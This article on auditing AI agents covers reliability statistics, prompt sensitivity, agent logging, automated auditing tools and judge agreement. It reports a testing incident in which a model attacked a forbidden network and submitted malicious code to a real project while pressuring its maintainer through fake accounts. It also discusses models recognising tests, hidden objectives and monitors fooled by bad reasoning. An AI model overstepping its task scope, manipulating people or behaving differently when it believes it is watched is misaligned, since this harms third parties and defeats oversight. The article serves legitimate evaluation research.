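0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

With ten alarms a year, the factory would get through only about one year in three without a mistake. To raise that to nine years in ten, the agent would have to handle about 99% of alarms correctly.

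The 35% figure is based on the assumption that all alarms are equally hard. An agent that always handles nine types of alarm correctly and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but it has a failure mode that an engineer can find and repair. An auditor who tries each type only once can't distinguish this agent from one that is slightly unreliable on every type, so the auditor has to repeat the same alarms.

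If the agent succeeds in c of n runs on one type of alarm, the auditor can estimate the chance that k new runs would all succeed as

(number of ways to pick k of the c successes) / (number of ways to pick k of the n runs).

With nine successes in ten runs, the estimated chance of three successes in a row is 84/120, or 70%. Averaging this estimate over the types of alarm gives a figure for the whole claim.

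The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Updates on AISI's work* that letting agents use more computing power changes how capable they appear. An auditor should therefore give an agent the same limits on time and computing power that it has when deployed.

Randomness also makes it harder to notice that the provider has changed the model. Suppose the agent handled 90% of 200 test alarms last month and handles 85% of 200 this month. The standard error of the difference is about 3.3 percentage points, so the five-point drop could easily be chance. The factory would need about 680 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that size. It is cheaper to buy access to a fixed version of the model, if the provider offers one, and to repeat the audit before switching.

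### Rewording, stray text and changed tool results

The wording of a question can change a model's answer even when the facts stay the same, as with the frayed wires in *RobustMAD*. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that a user's phrasing affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Text unrelated to the task can also cause errors. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev and colleagues added irrelevant sentences, such as a remark about how much cats sleep, to mathematics problems. This more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. They searched for harmful sentences with a cheaper model and then tried them on stronger ones, so the test is closer to an attack than to the stray text in an ordinary log.

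Spreading a task over a conversation seems to lower performance more than rewording it does. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), split complete instructions into pieces and revealed one piece per message. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by 39% on average. When they put all the pieces in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the new wording explains little of the loss. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so an auditor would do better to reuse the study designs than to rely on the figures.

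For agents, the auditor can also alter what the tools return, much as *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* tampered with its agents' evidence. At the factory, the auditor could make the maintenance system time out after accepting a booking, then check whether the agent books a second cleaning.

### What the agent has to record

That check works only if the agent's log shows both bookings. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a log that only records that an action happened and one with enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry showing that an agent queried a database is of little use without the query and the data returned.

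An agent's failed attempts also matter to an auditor. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the email and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or was trying to get around them.

Nian and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts: the agent followed the rule, it broke the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. If the rule is "a person must approve any cleaning that stops the line" and the log has no field for approvals, only the third verdict is justified, however many other entries the log contains. They also want logs that reveal any later alteration. In their tests, checking each action beforehand and keeping such a log added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a poor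 reason to skip either. Good records matter most when nobody can rerun the agent, as METR found when it investigated OpenAI's agents without being able to query the main model.

### How an auditing agent works

No team can write and read thousands of conversations by hand, so auditors increasingly use one model to test another. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for this. According to The Decoder, it is based on Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for testing language models. Inspect supplies the basic machinery, such as tool use, conversations of several turns and grading by a model. An audit with Petri has four steps:

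1. A person writes a brief, called a seed, that describes a situation and what to look for.
2. A model called the auditor turns the brief into a detailed scenario. It writes the user's messages and makes up the results of any tools.
3. The model under test, called the target, responds, and the auditor decides what happens next.
4. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception and summarises it, so that people know which transcripts to read.

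For the factory's agent, a brief might read: "According to the log, someone cleaned the lens this morning, but the images are still blurred. See whether the agent reports the conflict or invents an explanation." The auditor could then play an impatient quality manager who wants the line restarted.

For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers ran each target on 181 briefs with two different auditors, and three judges scored each of the resulting 362 transcripts. The researchers warn that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on how many of the briefs could provoke the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. For example, a deception score of 0.1 doesn't mean that the model will deceive a tenth of its users.

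Anthropic's other tool, Bloom, released in December 2025, estimates how often a single behaviour occurs. The user describes the behaviour, and Bloom works out what would count as an example, generates many scenarios that might bring it out, runs them and judges the results. Because Bloom writes new scenarios each time, a report must include the settings file for anyone to repeat the test. Bloom comes closer to providing what a robustness claim needs, but it still measures the rate among invented scenarios. The factory would have to compare those scenarios with its real alarms.

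Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in May 2026 it handed the tool to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The handover removes one conflict of interest. But if a developer keeps using the same public briefs while improving its models, good scores on them will gradually mean less. The same happens when engineers repeatedly test a repair on the same cases.

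### Whether these auditors find faults, and whether judges agree with people

Researchers can test an auditor by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the auditor finds it. In July 2025 Anthropic tried this with a language model that it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. An investigating agent identified the objective in 13% of its attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. A single report of no fault from such an agent is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden fault.

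Bloom did better on an easier problem, since it was given the behaviour to look for, whereas the investigating agent had to discover it. Bloom's developers instructed models to show ten different quirks, and Bloom could tell these models from ordinary ones for nine of the quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, a manual review found that the ordinary model showed the behaviour about as often as the instructed one.

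Bloom's developers also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. A high rank correlation means the judge puts transcripts in nearly the same order as people do. It doesn't show that the judge and people agree on which transcripts are acceptable, since adding two points to every one of the judge's scores wouldn't change the correlation.

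A claim that uses a pass mark depends on where that mark is set. The rate at which the judge agrees with people can also mislead. If ten of 100 emails are bad, a judge that approves all of them agrees with people 90% of the time but misses every bad one. The factory should have two people grade a sample of emails that includes plenty of bad ones, and count the judge's misses and false alarms separately. If the two people often disagree, the factory should rewrite the acceptance criterion before attributing the errors to the judge.

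### An agent that didn't stop

AISI's own tests produced the most serious recent example of an agent ignoring information that should have changed its behaviour. In July 2026 the institute was measuring how well models could hack by having them retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that the models had open internet access and that some safety filters were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI found no actual harm.

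Faults in the test contributed to the failures. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the instructions for some tasks prohibited using the network that the solution required. In seven of ten runs with these instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network. An audit with fewer runs could have missed the problem. If all 43 runs had carried the same risk, an auditor who stopped after five would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

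Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools to find out whether better information would have stopped the model. When an agent's transcript gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

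After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an order would normally appear in the main instructions, not in a summary, so the model may have given it less weight than usual.

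This resembles one of CheckList's directional tests. The agent's answers changed in the expected direction but its actions didn't, so an auditor who only asked it about its rules would have passed it.

The result also depended on which question the researchers asked. Six of the seven models in this experiment often contradicted their own actions when asked whether the attack would cause harm. The contradiction was clear in only three models when the question was whether the maintainer was real.

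Reading the model's reasoning didn't solve the problem either. In the runs where models attacked, they considered possible harm to real people only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported carrying on with the attack, so a monitor that trusted such reasoning could easily approve it.

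### Did the newer models improve, or did they notice the test?

Järviniemi and colleagues then used Petri to build 100 simulated hacking tasks and ran eight models on them. In each task, the model could go beyond its assigned target and attack a third party's software.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|
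| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column is only a rough guide because it comes from the models' written reasoning, but it shows a difference between two models that both scored 0%. GPT-5.5 mostly chose not to attack because the attack looked difficult, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, because it often reached its transcript limit before finishing.

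The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in use, so its good result is weaker evidence of how it behaves in the conditions the audit is meant to cover.

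According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI say they can't confidently attribute it to the models' alignment, because the models also recognized the test more often.

A rough calculation shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognises a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5. If it recognises the test in a share a of runs, its attack rate is

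(1 − a) × 60%.

For this to equal 0.3%, a must be 99.5%. It is a lot to assume that the model's recognition is that reliable, which gives some support to the view that training helped. But the model may not write down everything it recognises, so the transcripts can't rule out recognition that reliable.

Believing that its surroundings are fake may have the opposite effect on a model from suspecting that its behaviour is being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it still attacked in 32%, possibly because it thought nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously when a model calls its surroundings simulated, because Mythos 5 did so while attacking a real person. Evaluators therefore have much more reason to doubt a pass than a failure when a model recognises an evaluation.

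### Attempts to make tests realistic

One way to make models less likely to recognize a test is to remove the signs of one. Anthropic added a classifier to Petri that checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite if the message seems implausible. Researchers also rewrote the briefs, adding specific names and places and making the temptations less obvious. On Claude models, the two measures together cut the rate at which models mentioned being tested by a median of 47.3%, compared with 21.7% for the new briefs alone and 37.2% for the classifier alone.

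For most models, the rate of misbehaviour stayed about the same as these mentions became rarer. This suggests that recognition didn't cause those results, though the models are older than the ones in the AISI study. After the changes, some models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they no longer noticed the opportunity. An auditor could mistake that for good behaviour, so the report should include how often the model noticed the opportunity.

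Some signs that a scenario is a test can't be removed without ruining the test. For example, a test of what an agent does with sensitive information has to include some. Agents can also infer a lot from small traces. UK AISI reports that an open-source agent it put in an isolated environment identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the operators was, despite the institute's initial countermeasures.

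Fewer mentions of a test may also mean only that models have stopped writing down when they detect a possible one. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person they were talking to, but that this is no longer visible in newer models. Auditors with white-box access can also suppress the internal activity linked to recognising a test and see whether behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

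Real use provides the most realistic test of a model. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that such samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Testing a dangerous system in real conditions can also do harm, as the July incident showed. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests.

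The factory has an easier task because its agent uses only a few tools, which the factory can copy. It could replay last year's alarms in a copy of the maintenance system, with the original logs and messages. It could also have the agent draft a response to each live alarm for a few months while a person decides what to send. If the agent does clearly worse on live alarms than on the auditor's invented ones, the invented ones are too easy or too obviously tests. The auditor would still have to invent faults that haven't happened yet, such as the maintenance system accepting a booking and then losing it.
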